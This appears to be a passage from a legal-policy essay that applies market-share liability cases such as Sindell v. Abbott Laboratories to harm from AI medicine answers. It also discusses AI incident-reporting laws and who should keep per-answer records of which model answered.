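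California's courts have made exceptions. In Summers v. Tice (1948), two hunters negligently fired towards a third man, and a shot hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it had come from. The court held each hunter liable for the whole injury unless he could prove that his shot was not the cause.

The Supreme Court of California built on that case in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Between 1941 and 1971, companies sold the synthetic hormone DES to prevent miscarriages. Some daughters of women who took it developed cancer at least 10 or 12 years later. Judith Sindell had a tumour and could not find out which company had made her mother's pills. About 200 companies had produced DES, and only five were involved in the appeal.

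The judges would not apply the hunters' rule unchanged, because the responsible company might not be among the five defendants. They also rejected a theory from a blasting-cap case, because the 200 makers of DES had no similar connection to one another. In the blasting-cap case, six manufacturers made up almost the whole industry and had left some of their safety work to a trade association.

The court created a new rule by a vote of four to three. If a plaintiff sues the makers of a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken, each maker pays a part of the damages equal to its share of the market. A company can avoid paying by proving that it couldn't have made the pills her mother took. One company had already done so by showing that it started making DES only after Sindell was born.

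The rule is inaccurate in a single case but should be roughly accurate over many. Suppose a company made 30% of the pills and 1,000 women each win $1 million. If everyone knew whose pills each woman's mother had taken, the company would pay about 300 women in full, or about $300 million. Under the new rule, it pays each of the 1,000 women $300,000, which also totals $300 million.

Justice Frank Richardson, dissenting, objected that a company would have to pay even when it had very probably played no part in the plaintiff's injury. He also complained that the majority had not defined a "substantial" share. In 1985 the Supreme Court of California decided that a manufacturer's 10% share of national sales was not substantial. In 1988 the court added that each company owes only its own share, so if companies with 40% of the market have closed, the plaintiff cannot recover 40% of the damages.

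### Why traffic shares are a poor guide to blame

The medicines assistant seems at first to be an easier case than DES, because the gateway's bills show that model A gives 60% of the answers, B 30% and C 10%, and the pharmacy can name every company that runs them. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) includes market-share liability among the existing doctrines that courts might apply to AI.

But *Write This Down* (Page, 2019) points out that every unit of DES was chemically identical. A company that sold 30% of the pills therefore caused about 30% of the harm. Models A, B and C make mistakes at different rates. The table uses invented error rates for 10,000 questions about missed warfarin doses and an award of $100,000.

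| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Dangerous answers per 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Dangerous answers in total | 6 | 30 | 40 |
| Payment by share of traffic | $60,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Payment by share of dangerous answers | $7,900 | $39,500 | $52,600 |

Splitting the award in proportion to traffic would make the safest model's provider pay the most. Splitting it in proportion to dangerous answers is fairer, but the court would need error rates for the versions in use at the time, and outsiders can't measure those rates once a provider has retired a version.

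Even the fairer division would make some companies pay even though they did nothing wrong. Both hunters had fired carelessly, and every DES company in Sindell's complaint had allegedly sold a dangerous drug without proper warnings. But a model that gives one dangerous answer in 1,000 may be as safe as anyone can reasonably expect. If so, a court should leave out model A's provider and recalculate the others' shares.

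Model C's two hosts are the closest match to the DES companies, because they should be running identical weights. If the weights are faulty, splitting C's share equally between the two hosts makes sense. But the developer of the weights is then an obvious party to sue, and the customer can identify it without knowing which host answered. If one host caused the fault by rounding the weights in its copy, the two products were not identical and the comparison fails again.

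The reason for the missing evidence also differs. The judges in Sindell's case attributed the loss of evidence to the passage of time, not to the companies. They contrasted her case with Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel (1970), in which a father and son died in a hotel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required in place of one. Nobody saw them drown. The court made the hotel prove that its failure had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness.

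A company that could have recorded the route for a few dollars a month is more like the hotel than a DES manufacturer. However, the hotel had broken a safety law, so a customer who wanted to use the hotel case would first have to find a law that required the company to keep the record.

### US reporting laws and bills

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of the largest models must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These include injuries that follow the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model, and certain disasters that harm more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A wrong paracetamol dose would not qualify, even if 180 families received it. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1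 January 2027, has a similar focus and a 72-hour reporting deadline. Neither law requires a developer or a pharmacy to record which model wrote each answer.

In early December 2026, Congress was considering three major AI proposals. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One, the draft SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. To hold a developer liable, a customer would still need to know whose model had harmed her, but Transformer's summary of the proposals includes no duty to keep records of individual answers.

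### Who should have to keep the record

One argument for putting the duty on model providers is that only they can see which version ran. In its model bill, the Future of Life Institute similarly cites developers' "functionally exclusive access" to design choices, training data and test results as a reason to hold them liable. In a summary of a second bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies that can't test or fix the model. But that bill would not help one injured child, because it covers only catastrophes, such as those with at least 100 deaths.

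One argument for putting the duty on the product company, here the pharmacy, is that it picked the three models, accepted an alias for B and set the fallback rules. It also holds the customer's account and the text she saw. A customer needs one company to complain to, and the EU directive already gives her one. If every provider had to keep a searchable record of each patient's question, more companies would hold sensitive health data.

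These arguments mostly concern different parts of the record. Of the 20 fields in the sample record for the 2 December answer, eight come from the provider, six from the gateway and six from the pharmacy's application. A law could require each company to supply its own fields when the answer is served, and require the pharmacy to store all 20, so providers wouldn't have to keep patients' questions. This seems better than giving the whole duty to the pharmacy, which can't discover the version on its own, or to the provider, which can't find the customer.

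The law would also need a penalty for missing fields. It could make the company that left one out pay for any resulting loss, much as the EU's one-month rule does with distributors. If the gateway failed to record which of model C's hosts had answered, it would pay what the pharmacy could have recovered from the host at fault. Small companies would need time to adapt, and a provider outside the country might ignore the rule. A dishonest host could also fill in every field but give a false model name, so the pharmacy would still have to test its hosts or require attestation.
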